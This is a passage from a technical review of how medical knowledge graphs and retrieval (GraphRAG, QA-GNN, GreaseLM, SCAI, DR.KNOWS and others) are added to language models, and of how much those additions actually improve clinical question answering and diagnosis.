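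QA-GNN compresses the whole question into one vector before the graph has any influence on how the model reads it. Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that limit in *GreaseLM*. Its first layers process only the text. Each later layer does three things: a language-model layer updates the vectors of the words, a graph layer updates those of the concepts, and a small network mixes one vector from each side:

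$$[h_{int};\,e_{int}]=\text{MInt}\big([\tilde h_{int};\,\tilde e_{int}]\big)$$

The vector $\tilde h_{int}$ belongs to a special token added to the text, and $\tilde e_{int}$ to a special node connected to the linked concepts. The network mixes only these two vectors. In the next layer, the words draw on the special token and the concepts draw on the special node, so information spreads in both directions, one layer at a time. A word like "except" can then change how much weight a concept gets while the network is still processing the graph.

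Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an everyday question containing the word "unlikely", where the weight on a misleading concept rose in the middle layers and fell again by the end. However, they chose that example, and it is only one case. More broadly, *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) found that a simple module that does little more than count beat all the existing graph networks on two sets of commonsense questions, so the elaborate update rule may do less reasoning than it appears to.

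### Writing the facts into the prompt

The other form of delivery is to write the triples as text in the prompt, which requires no graph network. Klila and colleagues do this with their UMLS graph and Llama 3.1 8B. Their system uses a vector search to find passages similar to the question, then expands from those passages into the graph.

Some systems write out whole paths from the graph for the model. *CliQ-RRG* (2026), which drafts radiology reports, predicts diseases from an image, searches the graph a limited distance out from them, ranks the paths it finds and adds the best ones to the draft report's context. DR.KNOWS, which predicts diagnoses from hospital notes, uses a graph network to choose the paths that go into the prompt.

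For the hyperuricemia question, Hu and colleagues give the model the two triples and the five guideline passages most similar to the question. One of those passages adds that patients with hyperuricemia should be cautious with the drugs, while patients with gout should not take them. The model names both classes of drug in its answer and cites that passage.

Text in a prompt is easy to inspect, but the model may misuse it. It can overlook a triple in a long list, read a relation backwards, or rely instead on what it learned in training. Irrelevant triples take up space and may lead the model to a wrong answer. A false triple looks like a true one unless the prompt indicates how reliable each one is.

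### GraphRAG and its medical versions

Besides its general sense, GraphRAG is the name of a specific method that Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft present in *From Local to Global*. They designed it for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are, which ordinary RAG handles badly because no single passage contains the answer. It works as follows:

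1. A program cuts the documents into chunks of about 600 tokens. A language model lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each.
2. The program merges entities with the same name into one node. A relationship that turns up repeatedly gets more weight.
3. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and keeps subdividing them until no further split is possible.
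4. The language model writes a summary of each community, using the summaries of small communities to write those of larger ones where the details would not fit.
5. When a question arrives, the model drafts partial answers from batches of summaries and rates each draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. It then combines the most helpful drafts into one answer.

Steps 1 to 4 took 281 minutes for a collection of about a million tokens. Answering from the top-level summaries then used over 97% fewer tokens than working through the source text.

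The merging in step 2 depends on exact spelling, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would become two nodes. Edge and colleagues expect this to do little harm because duplicates tend to end up in the same community. That seems fair for summaries, but a program that looks up the neighbours of only one name could miss every fact attached to the other.

Medical versions use the standard vocabularies again. Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) built *MED-COPILOT* on 118 guidelines from the WHO and 525 from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. They split each guideline along its own divisions, so each unit holds one recommendation or decision step. Software then maps the entities to SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and a drug classification, and stores limits such as patient age with the relations. The system retrieves community summaries with links to the original sections, and can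 also fetch records of similar patients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that turning a narrative recommendation into relations may lose some of its context.

*Medical Graph RAG* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes MedGraphRAG, a system that links three graphs. The top graph is built from a hospital's own patient records, and the middle one from medical papers and textbooks. The bottom one is the UMLS. The lower two are the same for every user, so a hospital has to build only the top one.

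Suppose a patient's record mentions furosemide, a diuretic. A language model extracts the drug as an entity with a name, a UMLS semantic type and a short description of its context in the record. The program compares the entity's vector with those of entities in the literature graph and links it to those whose cosine similarity reaches a threshold, which Wu and colleagues generally set at 0.5. It links the literature entities to UMLS concepts in the same way. These links connect the drug in the record to a published source and a definition.

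Wu and colleagues replace GraphRAG's communities with tags, because medical text usually fits a few standard headings. Each chunk of a record has its own small graph, and the language model summarises that graph under headings such as symptoms, patient history and medication. The system groups similar summaries into broader ones, up to 12 layers. To answer a question, it works down from the broadest layer, picking the most similar summary each time, until it reaches one small graph. The model drafts an answer from the entities in that graph and their neighbours in all three graphs. It then works back up, revising the draft with each broader summary.

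In their experiments, Wu and colleagues took the 60 best-matching entities and their neighbours up to 16 steps away. In a graph as dense as the UMLS, that would be far too much for a prompt without further cutting. Another weakness is that the links between the graphs are based only on the similarity of two descriptions. The links give clinicians sources to check, but clinicians do need to check them, because a linked paper may be about the right drug and still not support the statement in the answer.

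Other systems build a graph from patient records alone. Thio, Lewis and colleagues (2026) describe one called MediGRAF in *Unlocking electronic health records*. MediGRAF replaces the entity linker with a language model that translates a clinician's question into a database query, while a parallel vector search covers the free-text notes. If the model misunderstands the question, the query can run without an error and still return the wrong records. Each patient has a separate graph, so two patients with pneumonia have two pneumonia nodes. This separation keeps one patient's data out of another's answers.

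*CuraView*, by Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026), uses a patient's graph to check text a model has already written. For each sentence of a discharge summary, it retrieves evidence from the record and grades it on four levels, from strong support to direct contradiction. Extraction prompts written for medicine reduced the average graph from 240 entities to 58 and joined its seven disconnected pieces into one.

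### Graphs that language models build, and how far to trust them

Experts can't write out every guideline by hand as triples, so several groups now use language models to extract them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for clinical indicators, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, in 38 guidelines, as described in *Automated Construction of Medical Indicator Knowledge Graphs*. They first decided which types of entity and relation the graph could contain. A search program then found the relevant guideline passages, a language model extracted triples from them, and software merged synonyms and duplicates. Experts reviewed the results and refined the prompts. Experts checked 240 triples and found 212 (88%) correct.

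Their table of representative indicators shows how an error can go undetected in such a process. It gives the normal range of testosterone in men as 300 to 1,000 nanograms per litre, but the usual range is 300 to 1,000 nanograms per decilitre, which is ten times higher. Whether a model or a person made the mistake, it would pass any check on types and relations, because a reference range is the kind of value that belongs there.

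Hu and colleagues deal with unreliable triples by grading them and keeping the grade. Three language models extract triples independently from each guideline passage. The program then scores each triple on two things. The first, SchemaConf, measures how well the triple fits the graph's rules: whether its names and relation are known, whether the types are allowed and whether the direction is right. The second, EvidScore, measures the evidence for it:

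$$\text{EvidScore}=0.30\,E_{model}+0.20\,E_{freq}+0.50\,E_{human}$$

$E_{model}$ is the share of the models that extracted the triple, and $E_{freq}$ rises with the number of passages that contain it. $E_{human}$ is 1 if a reviewer accepted the triple and 0.5 if nobody reviewed it. The reliability score combines the two measures:

$$Q(t)=0.3\,\text{SchemaConf}(t)+0.7\,\text{EvidScore}(t)$$

Triples that score at least 0.85 form the core tier, those from 0.70 up to 0.85 the extended tier, and the rest the exploratory tier. With these weights, a triple that fits the rules perfectly but that only one model found, in one passage, scores about 0.59 and falls in the exploratory tier. If a reviewer approves it, its score rises to about 0.77 and it moves to the extended tier.

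Each triple keeps its score and tier when the system answers questions. The score affects the ranking, as in the hyperuricemia example, and the triples are sorted by tier in the prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to rely on core facts first and never to present an exploratory fact as a definite conclusion. For high-risk matters such as doses and contraindications, exploratory facts serve only as background.

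Grading matters because many of the triples are wrong. Experts checked 1,888 triples sampled from a newer edition of the guidelines and found 859 incorrect. That edition supplied more than half of the final graph. Most of the errors were statements that the passage contradicted or did not support. Another 57 were true only for certain patients, but the extraction had dropped the condition. These errors are perhaps more dangerous because they read like general rules. The reliability score helps somewhat, as a correct triple outscores an incorrect one about 75% of the time.

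Adding the reliability score to the ranking reduced the share of answers that left out a required fact from 8.3% to 5.0% on 301 questions. This evidence is modest, partly because Hu and colleagues made the questions from paths in their own graph, so the graph always contained the required fact. GLM-4-Plus, one of the three models that extracted the triples, also wrote the answers and judged most of them. Two diabetes clinicians who didn't know which system had written which answer preferred the full system to a model without retrieval, but they did not compare versions with and without the score.

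### Compared with training the facts into the weights

An outside graph is easier to update than a model's weights, but the amount of work depends on the system. When a guideline changes, Hu and colleagues need to rescore only the triples that the change affects. GraphRAG's community summaries go out of date when the facts they summarize change. QA-GNN and GreaseLM can take in a new concept, but a new type of relation would need more training, because the network learns how to treat each type. The language model's weights also still hold what it learned before, so an old fact may conflict with the corrected one in the prompt.

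A prompt also records the facts the model received. In the hyperuricemia case, the model cited one passage, but the two triples have stored links to three passages, and a clinician can read them all. Nobody could recover nearly as much from a model trained on the same triples. However, the record does not prove that the model relied on those facts. Graph networks are harder to follow because they blend the triples into vectors before the answer appears, and their attention weights are at best a hint about which triples affected it.

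Once training is over, a model with the facts in its weights needs less computation to answer because it doesn't have to look them up. A system with an outside graph has to link each question to the graph, search it and prune the results, and the retrieved facts lengthen every prompt. QA-GNN's pruning step alone scores every candidate concept with a language model, separately for each answer option. According to *Self-MedRAG* (2026), a study of retrieval for medical questions, graph-based systems also take extra work to build, index and maintain. A hospital that updates its guidelines often may still find an outside graph less expensive than repeated training.

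Klila and colleagues trained the facts into BERT-type models but put them in the prompt of a Llama model, so their comparison can't show which method would give the same model better answers.

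## What does added medical knowledge achieve on clinical language tasks?

Added knowledge helps most when a task requires information that a graph records directly, and when the model had little medical knowledge already. Matching a name to its code is almost exactly this kind of task, and the gains are large. Gains on examination questions are mostly smaller. On diagnosis from hospital notes, automatic scores went up, but clinicians saw no overall difference. Retrieval has lowered the scores of the strongest models.

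### Matching names to codes

Term normalisation turns what a clinician or patient wrote into a standard term, and coding stores that term as a code that software can count and search. Both depend on entity linking. Training SapBERT on UMLS synonyms brought large gains in entity linking, including on patients' posts about side effects. The UMLS lists many of the synonyms used in the tests, so this training comes close to teaching the model the answers. SapBERT still got almost half the links wrong when it had to choose among millions of concepts.

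Results on hospital records can be much better. *Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence vs Native Large Language Model Performance* (Elkin, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a program called HD-NLP, which matches text to terms from SNOMED CT, RxNorm and a vocabulary of laboratory tests. The paper cites earlier tests in which HD-NLP found 99.7% of the clinical problems in health records, and 99.8% of its matches were correct. This is probably partly because clinicians name problems in fairly standard phrases, while patients describe side effects in their own words.

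### Research questions: pretraining against GraphRAG

Klila and colleagues tested two ways of adding the same UMLS release to language models, continual pretraining and GraphRAG. They used BioASQ and PubMedQA, whose answers are yes, no or maybe. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after UMLS was added.

| Model | How the UMLS was added | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Continual pretraining | 50.7 → 53.0 | 66.6 → 71.6 |
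| BioBERT | Continual pretraining | 52.8 → 54.2 | 79.7 → 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | GraphRAG | 51.2 → 54.4 | 75.0 → 80.0 |

BERT gained less than one point or nothing on four other tasks, such as finding drug interactions in text. BioBERT lost four points on BioASQ, so the additional training seems to have made it worse at something it already did well.

Llama gained 3.2 points on PubMedQA and 5.0 on BioASQ without any retraining. The test sets have only 500 and 140 questions, so these gains amount to 16 and 7 more correct answers. On BioASQ, Llama with GraphRAG only matched plain BioBERT (80.0% against 79.7%), an older model with about one-seventieth as many parameters. On PubMedQA, PubMedBERT had reached 63.1% in the BALI experiments, well above every PubMedQA score in the table.

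Klila and colleagues show one of the corrected answers. Asked "Is ibudilast effective for multiple sclerosis?", Llama answered no on its own but yes with the graph. The path in the prompt ran from ibudilast to multiple sclerosis through a node called "CTRP Terminology". That node stands for a list of terms, and the two relations record only that both names appear on it, so the path contains no evidence that the drug works. Llama may have treated any connection as a reason to answer yes, which would help on questions whose correct answer is yes and hurt on the others.

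### Licensing examinations: SCAI

Elkin and colleagues built Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) at the University at Buffalo. They ran HD-NLP over clinical guidelines, drug labels, research literature and other references, and ended up with 13.7 million triples of 40 relation types. When a question comes in, the program:

1. finds the medical codes in the question,
2. looks up other codes with similar vectors,
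3. retrieves the triples attached to all of them, and
4. writes those triples into the prompt as sentences.

Elkin and colleagues kept the prompt short by allowing only the 13 relation types they thought most useful for examination questions, such as "causes", "treats" and "has contraindication". Over 90% of the remaining triples are about adverse reactions and contraindications. Only about 3% record what causes a disease, how it presents or which test diagnoses it.

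The study tested three Llama models on sample questions from the three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), excluding questions with images. The passing mark is about 60%. The figures are percentages of correct answers without and with SCAI.

| Examination | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (87 questions) | 33.3 → 55.2 | 86.2 → 92.0 | 88.5 → 90.8 |
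| Step 2 (103 questions) | 48.5 → 54.4 | 73.8 → 79.6 | 78.6 → 84.5 |
| Step 3 (123 questions) | 48.0 → 60.2 | 87.0 → 91.1 | 87.0 → 95.1 |

All nine scores rose, and five of the increases were statistically significant. Across all 313 questions, the smallest model gained about 13 percentage points and the other two gained 5 to 6. But the largest model's wrong answers fell by more than a third, from 48 to 30, while the smallest model's fell by less than a quarter. SCAI is therefore the best evidence here that curated triples can still help a fairly strong model.

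The two larger models may have been trained on the sample questions, which date from 2022 and 2023 and were public before Meta released the models. That would raise the scores with and without SCAI, so both are harder to interpret. The paper's "confabulation rate" is just the share of wrong answers, so it gives no separate evidence that SCAI reduces invented facts.

The paper's worked example is also puzzling. A young woman has urinary symptoms whenever she is about to fly, and the correct next step is behavioural therapy. Llama 2 13B first chose to reassure her, then chose correctly with SCAI. But the facts printed from the SCAI prompt were that abnormal vital signs predispose to pneumonia, that urinalysis diagnoses two unrelated findings, and that oral contraceptives cause missed periods, none of which is relevant to the choice. The full prompt was longer and may have included relevant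 facts, but changing a prompt can also change a weak model's answer for no medical reason.

The University at Buffalo's *AI Tool Enhances Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) says SCAI has 66 million facts and calls it the most accurate clinical AI tool to date, ahead of most doctors and all other current AI models on Step 3. But the journal paper's experiment used 13.7 million triples and compared three Llama models with and without them. It didn't test doctors or any other company's models on the same questions, so it can't support that ranking.

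### Diagnoses from hospital notes: DR.KNOWS

Unlike examination questions, hospital notes don't come with a list of options. *Towards knowledge-infused automated disease diagnosis assistant* reports a modest gain on a disease prediction task. Its model, which draws on a medical knowledge graph, was right 64.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for SapBERT. DR.KNOWS is a more ambitious attempt, and its developers had clinicians judge the results.

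A daily progress note records what the patient reports, what the staff measured, an overall assessment and a plan. The task is to predict the active diagnoses listed in the plan from the rest of the note. In *Large Language Models and Medical Knowledge Grounding for Diagnosis Prediction*, Gao, Li and colleagues used the part of the UMLS that comes from SNOMED CT. Concepts in their graph have a median of 368 neighbours, and some have as many as 33,000, so the main problem is choosing which links to follow. In the journal version, *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that a physician first cut the 270 relation types to the 107 most relevant to diagnosis. The physician kept "causative agent of", for example, and removed the inverse of "is a".

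Suppose a note mentions fever, cough and sepsis. DR.KNOWS links these to concepts and collects all their neighbours. Each concept gets a vector from SapBERT, which a graph network then updates using the concepts around it. Words like "recent" count for less, because their neighbours seldom lead to a disease. Each path from a starting concept to a neighbour also gets a vector $p_i$, which combines the concepts and the relation between them. The better of the two rankers that Gao and colleagues tried then compares the path with the note:

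$$\alpha_i=\sum_{a,b,c}(h_x)_a\,(h_v)_b\,(p_i)_c\,W_{abc}$$

Here $h_x$ is the vector for the note's text, $h_v$ is the vector for the concepts found in it, and $W$ holds a trained weight for every combination of one entry from each of the three vectors, so a path's value depends jointly on the text and the concepts. A small network turns $\alpha_i$ into a score.

The program then adds up the scores of all paths that lead to the same concept and keeps the concepts with the highest totals. For example, if a path from fever scores 0.4 and a path from cough scores 0.3 (invented numbers), and both lead to pneumonia, then pneumonia's total of 0.7 ranks above a concept that only fever leads to with a score of 0.5. The search continues one step from the concepts it kept. In Gao and colleagues' illustration, it arrives at "Pneumonia and influenza" and "Respiratory distress syndrome". When no neighbour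 looks suitable, the path stops.

Training rewards the program for choosing concepts that appear among the diagnoses in the plan. The score does not include how common a disease is or how often it causes a fever, and Gao and colleagues suggest adding these probabilities.

The first test evaluated the ranker on its own, using intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III. Its top six concepts included 37% of the correct diagnoses, and 19% of the concepts it chose were correct, for an F-score of 25.2. Listing every concept named in the note found 57% of the diagnoses, but only 14% of the listed concepts were correct, for an F-score of 21.1. The test counted only diagnoses within two graph steps of a concept in the note, so missing any other diagnosis did not lower the score.

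Next they wrote the paths as plain clauses, such as "Infectious Diseases has pathological process Pneumonia", and added them to the prompt of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). With five worked examples in the prompt, adding the paths raised the F-score for matching diagnostic concepts from 21.0 to 26.0 and ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows the reference list, from 21.2 to 25.4. Without worked examples, adding the paths raised the F-score by only two points and lowered ROUGE-L from 19.8 to 15.5.

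Two evaluators with medical training then rated ChatGPT's answers on 92 notes, after practising until they agreed well with two senior physicians. The median score for the diagnoses was about 66% both with and without the paths, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.63). The evaluators strongly agreed that the rationale was correct in 55% of cases with paths and 50% without, a small but statistically significant difference. But Gao and colleagues compared about a dozen aspects, so one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

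A plausible reason for the disagreement is that the paths contain standard SNOMED CT names. A model that copies such a name matches the reference more exactly, which raises the automatic score even when a clinician would have accepted the earlier wording. Gao and colleagues point out that the automatic measures cover only overlap in wording and concepts, while their evaluators scored several aspects of quality.

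Both parts of the system made errors. One path led from "Drug allergies" to an allergy to a particular antihistamine, though the note recorded no known drug allergies. Another led from "Consulting with" to "Consultation-action", which is correct but not useful. A third led correctly to cirrhosis of the liver, but ChatGPT left it out of its answer.

### Predicting death and readmission

Hospitals also want to know which patients are likely to die or to be readmitted soon after discharge. KARE, by Jiang and colleagues, applies GraphRAG to this problem. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach in a system called KAMELEON.

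KAMELEON has two stages. The first builds a graph from the UMLS, PubMed abstracts and triples generated by a language model, divides it into communities and summarises each one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then reads the patient's notes, the most relevant summaries and the records of similar patients, and writes a prediction with its reasoning. The second stage converts that reasoning into a vector and passes it to a conventional statistical classifier, along with vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and other coded data.

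The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. For readmission within 30 days, the same type of classifier scored 0.67 on the coded data alone and 0.85 in KAMELEON. For death in hospital, the best classifier on coded data scored 0.87 and the best version of KAMELEON scored 0.92. The readmission model flagged 79% of the patients who were readmitted, but only about one in eight of the patients it flagged were readmitted, because readmission is rare.

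The gain in predicting readmission is large and hard to explain. The language model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance, yet removing its reasoning from the second stage lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.70. Perhaps the reasoning text contains details from the notes that the classifier can use even when the language model draws the wrong conclusion. In the readmission tests, Datta and colleagues removed the reasoning, the prediction and the demographic data, but never the graph alone, so the tests don't isolate the graph's contribution.

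Datta and colleagues also reran KARE and got 0.49 for readmission and 0.52 for death. This is weak evidence against KARE, because they changed the language model and the data preparation, which they say contained errors. Their readmission figures for KARE imply that about 19% of the test patients came back, while the paper describes a test set in which 3.8% did. They therefore seem to have scored the two systems on different sets of patients for readmission.

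### What doctors found in the retrieved evidence

Most of these studies score only the final answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examines each step that leads to it. The system in that paper retrieves passages of text instead of triples, but like DR.KNOWS, it has to find the right evidence and then use it.

The study used 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the USMLE, and a list of the 1,924 facts that adequate answers must contain. A standard search program fetched 16 passages for each question from PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without the passages. Eighteen doctors and medical students made 80,482 judgements without knowing which model had written an answer or whether it had been given the passages.

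Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. The 16 passages together covered 41% of the required facts. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

The models then made poor use of the passages they received. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited about a quarter. Llama also cited many sources it had not been given. Kim and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand and could not trace 77% of them.

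Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on average. The share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The two doctors who rated the same answer often disagreed on factual accuracy, so the smaller change means little. When the search missed the evidence for a required fact, Llama covered 46.7% of such facts without retrieval and 39.4% with it, so the passages seem to have led the model to leave out things it already knew. When the search found the evidence and Llama cited it, coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%.

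### Small models and plain retrieval

*MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports much larger losses with two small models. Each model received the five best passages for every question in MedQA and MedMCQA, another set of multiple-choice medical questions. Mistral 7B fell from 52.6% to 50.6% on MedQA and from 46.3% to 41.6% on MedMCQA. Llama 3 8B lost about ten points on each, falling from 60.6% to 49.9% on MedQA and from 54.9% to 45.6% on MedMCQA.

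Seo and colleagues addressed this by training the models to judge evidence. GPT-5.1 wrote example solutions that drew a small graph from the passages, marked each answer option as supported, contradicted or undecided, and decided how much to rely on the passages. After training on about 3,200 of these examples, Llama reached 66.9% on MedQA and 57.3% on MedMCQA with the same passages. A version trained with every trace of the graph removed reached 62.3% and 55.9%, so the graph accounts for a few points of the gain. The models did better when they did not write out the graph at test time, partly because long graphs sometimes left no room for an answer. Seo and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same examination questions without retrieval, and such training would probably raise the scores somewhat by itself.

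Ma, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models*, build a UMLS subgraph for each answer option and use it to adjust how the model scores that option. With Llama 3 8B, they report 62.9% on MedQA and 61.0% on MedMCQA, which are 2 and 6 points above Seo and colleagues' figures for Llama without retrieval. However, the two studies' set-ups differ, and Ma and colleagues also trained their model for the task.

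Plain retrieval sometimes helps a small model. Kim and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52.8% to 62.0% on a sample of MedMCQA questions but lowered it from 67.2% to 63.6% on MedQA. They used a different search program, a wider collection of texts and 32 passages instead of five. A result from one RAG system is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform, even with the same model.

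### Gains against the strength of the model

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two weak steps. Their system searches with the model's own draft answer instead of the question, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements discards irrelevant passages. They compared it with plain retrieval on nine models, using 2,374 questions from five medical question sets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, from the weakest model to the strongest.

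| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

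Improved retrieval beat plain retrieval for every model. But its advantage over no retrieval shrank as models got stronger, from 6.6 points for the weakest model to a slight loss for the two strongest. Results for MedGemma, which Google adapted to medicine, were like those for general models of similar accuracy. On 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% alone, 80.4% with plain retrieval and 84.4% with improved retrieval.

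Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what the usual collections contain, so good passages add little while bad ones can still mislead. This explanation fits the figures well, but it fits SCAI less well, where a model that scored about 85% on its own gained nearly six points. SCAI's triples may distract less than whole passages, or its relation types may suit the USMLE unusually well. The difference could also come from a small set of public questions, and nobody has yet run the two systems on the same test.

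The improved system did help smaller models diagnose real patients from their notes. Kim and colleagues gave two Llama models the notes from 2,019 hospital dermatology consultations, with the diagnosis removed. The first diagnosis on the 8-billion-parameter model's list matched the record in 54.7% of cases, 10.5 percentage points more than without retrieval. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points. Privacy rules kept GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 out of this test. In a blinded review of 40 cases, dermatologists found that the 8-billion-parameter model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases with retrieval and six without.

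Searching with a draft answer can miss the right evidence when the draft is wrong. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had.

Kim and colleagues expect retrieval to stay useful for information a model cannot have learned, such as a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocols or the patient's record. Common benchmarks rarely test these. Retrieval probably also helps with rare diseases, since little is written about them and the HPO lists their abnormalities explicitly. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* reports better results than doctors, but that comparison does not show how much the curated links contributed.

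## How much of the gain comes from the graph itself?

A model may score higher with a knowledge graph than without one for reasons that have little to do with the graph's facts. The version with the graph often has more layers, more training or a longer prompt. Repeating a training run with a different random seed can also change a score by a point, which is about the size of many published gains. In October 2026 Zeng and colleagues published an audit of whether such gains can be traced to the UMLS. They reviewed 25 studies and retrained two well-known systems, QA-GNN and GreaseLM, with several versions of the graph, including one that was almost empty.

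### Twenty-five studies, many versions of the UMLS

Of the 25 studies, which date from 2020 to 2025, 21 (84%) do not state which UMLS release they used. The other four name four different releases, which range from about 3.4 to 4.7 million concepts. The release affects what a model receives. When Zeng and colleagues ran the linker scispaCy on the same MedQA questions with the first 2020 release and then the first 2021 release, the average number of linked concepts per question rose from 57.7 to 71.8.

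No study used a complete release. The Metathesaurus comes as 23 tables, and nearly every study used only the two that hold concept names and relations, leaving out the definitions and semantic types. The most common next step was to keep a single source vocabulary, and one group kept only four types of relation. Among the studies that reported their filters, no two used the same ones, and the reported graphs ranged from about 7,000 to 2.5 million concepts.

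A reader usually can't find out which facts a system had. Only 11 of the 25 groups published their code, and only six of those 11 gave enough detail for another researcher to reconstruct how the system linked, retrieved and used the facts.

### How little of the graph reaches the model

QA-GNN and GreaseLM use the same small graph, which Yasunaga and colleagues built from DrugBank and the Disease Database. When Zeng and colleagues limited scispaCy to those two sources, it found an average of 0.99 concepts in a MedQA question and 0.77 in the four answer options combined. When it could use every source in the same release, it found an average of 67.5 in the question.

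The options matter most in a multiple-choice test, because the system has to tell them apart. Zeng and colleagues inspected the processed files that the QA-GNN team had released. In the files for the MedQA test questions, 58.8% of the answer options have no linked concept, compared with only 3.3% of the question texts. An average of 0.99 concepts per question would leave more than 3.3% of questions with none, so the QA-GNN team's linking step was presumably looser than the one in the audit. GreaseLM's files are nearly the same. DRAGON, a later system with a broader graph, has no concept for 24.5% of the options.

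The options can be linked, since MetaMap left only about 1% of them without a concept. In the hand check of 40 options, MetaMap found a correct concept for all 40 and scispaCy for 36, but a smaller share of MetaMap's links were correct (35.6%, against 46.7% for scispaCy).

An answer option with no linked concept has no path to the question in the graph, but the program still requires an input. Zeng and colleagues read QA-GNN's code and found that it inserts the concept "Serine", an amino acid, if the question has no linked concept, and "Ethanol" if the option has none. GreaseLM and DRAGON do the same, and none of the three papers mentions it. An option such as "reassure the patient" could therefore reach the network with a node for alcohol attached.

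The choice of placeholder made no clear difference to QA-GNN. It scored 37.4% on MedQA with serine and ethanol as the placeholders, 38.0% with a random concept, and 37.9% when the program skipped retrieval for those cases. The standard deviations were 0.5 to 0.7 points.

When linking does succeed, it brings in too many neighbouring concepts, even if the UMLS is filtered. On PubMedQA questions, the number of concepts reached grew from hundreds at two steps to tens of thousands at five in DRAGON's smaller graph, and from thousands to over a million in the full UMLS. The rule for joining concepts matters as much as the number of steps. On MedQA, keeping everything that lies between any two linked concepts within two steps gave an average of 46,871 concepts, while keeping only what lies between a concept in the question and one in the answers gave 537.

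QA-GNN, GreaseLM and DRAGON all cut the subgraph for a question and one answer option to 200 concepts. In their released files, these subgraphs averaged about 298 concepts before the cut, and 70% to 73% were over the limit. After the cut, each subgraph kept an average of about 1.5 concepts from the answer side.

### Retraining QA-GNN and GreaseLM

These losses would matter less if the systems still gained from the evidence that did reach them. To test this, Zeng and colleagues retrained both systems on MedQA three times with each of seven graphs: four releases of the UMLS, a subset with only the sources that need no extra licence, the original subset from DrugBank and the Disease Database, and an empty graph containing only the two placeholders. They kept the published settings and started both systems from SapBERT. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

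| System | Published score | Published gain | Retrained with six graphs | Retrained with the empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 38.0 | 0.8 over SapBERT | 37.5 to 38.7 | 37.4 |
| GreaseLM | 38.5 | 0.5 over QA-GNN | 37.7 to 39.3 | 36.7 |

The MedQA test has 1,273 questions, so the published gains amount to about ten more correct answers for QA-GNN and six for GreaseLM. Both gains are smaller than the spread in scores between versions of the UMLS. QA-GNN scored lower with the empty graph than with any of the six other graphs, but the difference was within the variation between repeated runs.

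The size of the graph made no consistent difference either. GreaseLM scored 38.8% with the small graph that leaves about one concept per question, and 38.4%, 37.7% and 38.5% with the three most recent full releases. If the medical facts in the graph were raising the score, GreaseLM should have scored lower with the small graph.

With an empty graph, GreaseLM scored 1.0 to 2.6 points below the other versions, and its three runs agreed closely (a standard deviation of 0.2). Zeng and colleagues conclude that whether a graph helps depends on the system. The GreaseLM result is the best evidence in the audit that a graph can contribute, but it doesn't show that the facts in the graph did. The empty-graph version also scored below the published 37.2% of SapBERT, which has no graph layers. Perhaps the unused graph layers lowered its score, in which case part of the drop comes from the design.

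A network can also use a graph without using its medical content. *GNN is a Counter?* found that QA-GNN and two similar systems kept their accuracy on commonsense questions without the concepts' starting vectors, but that the link types were hard to remove. A simple counting module outscored those systems with about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with QA-GNN's 2.8 million. A system like QA-GNN may simply prefer the option with more connections to the question. Testing it with an empty graph removes those connections along with the medical content, so the test can't show whether the system was counting links or using the medical information in them.

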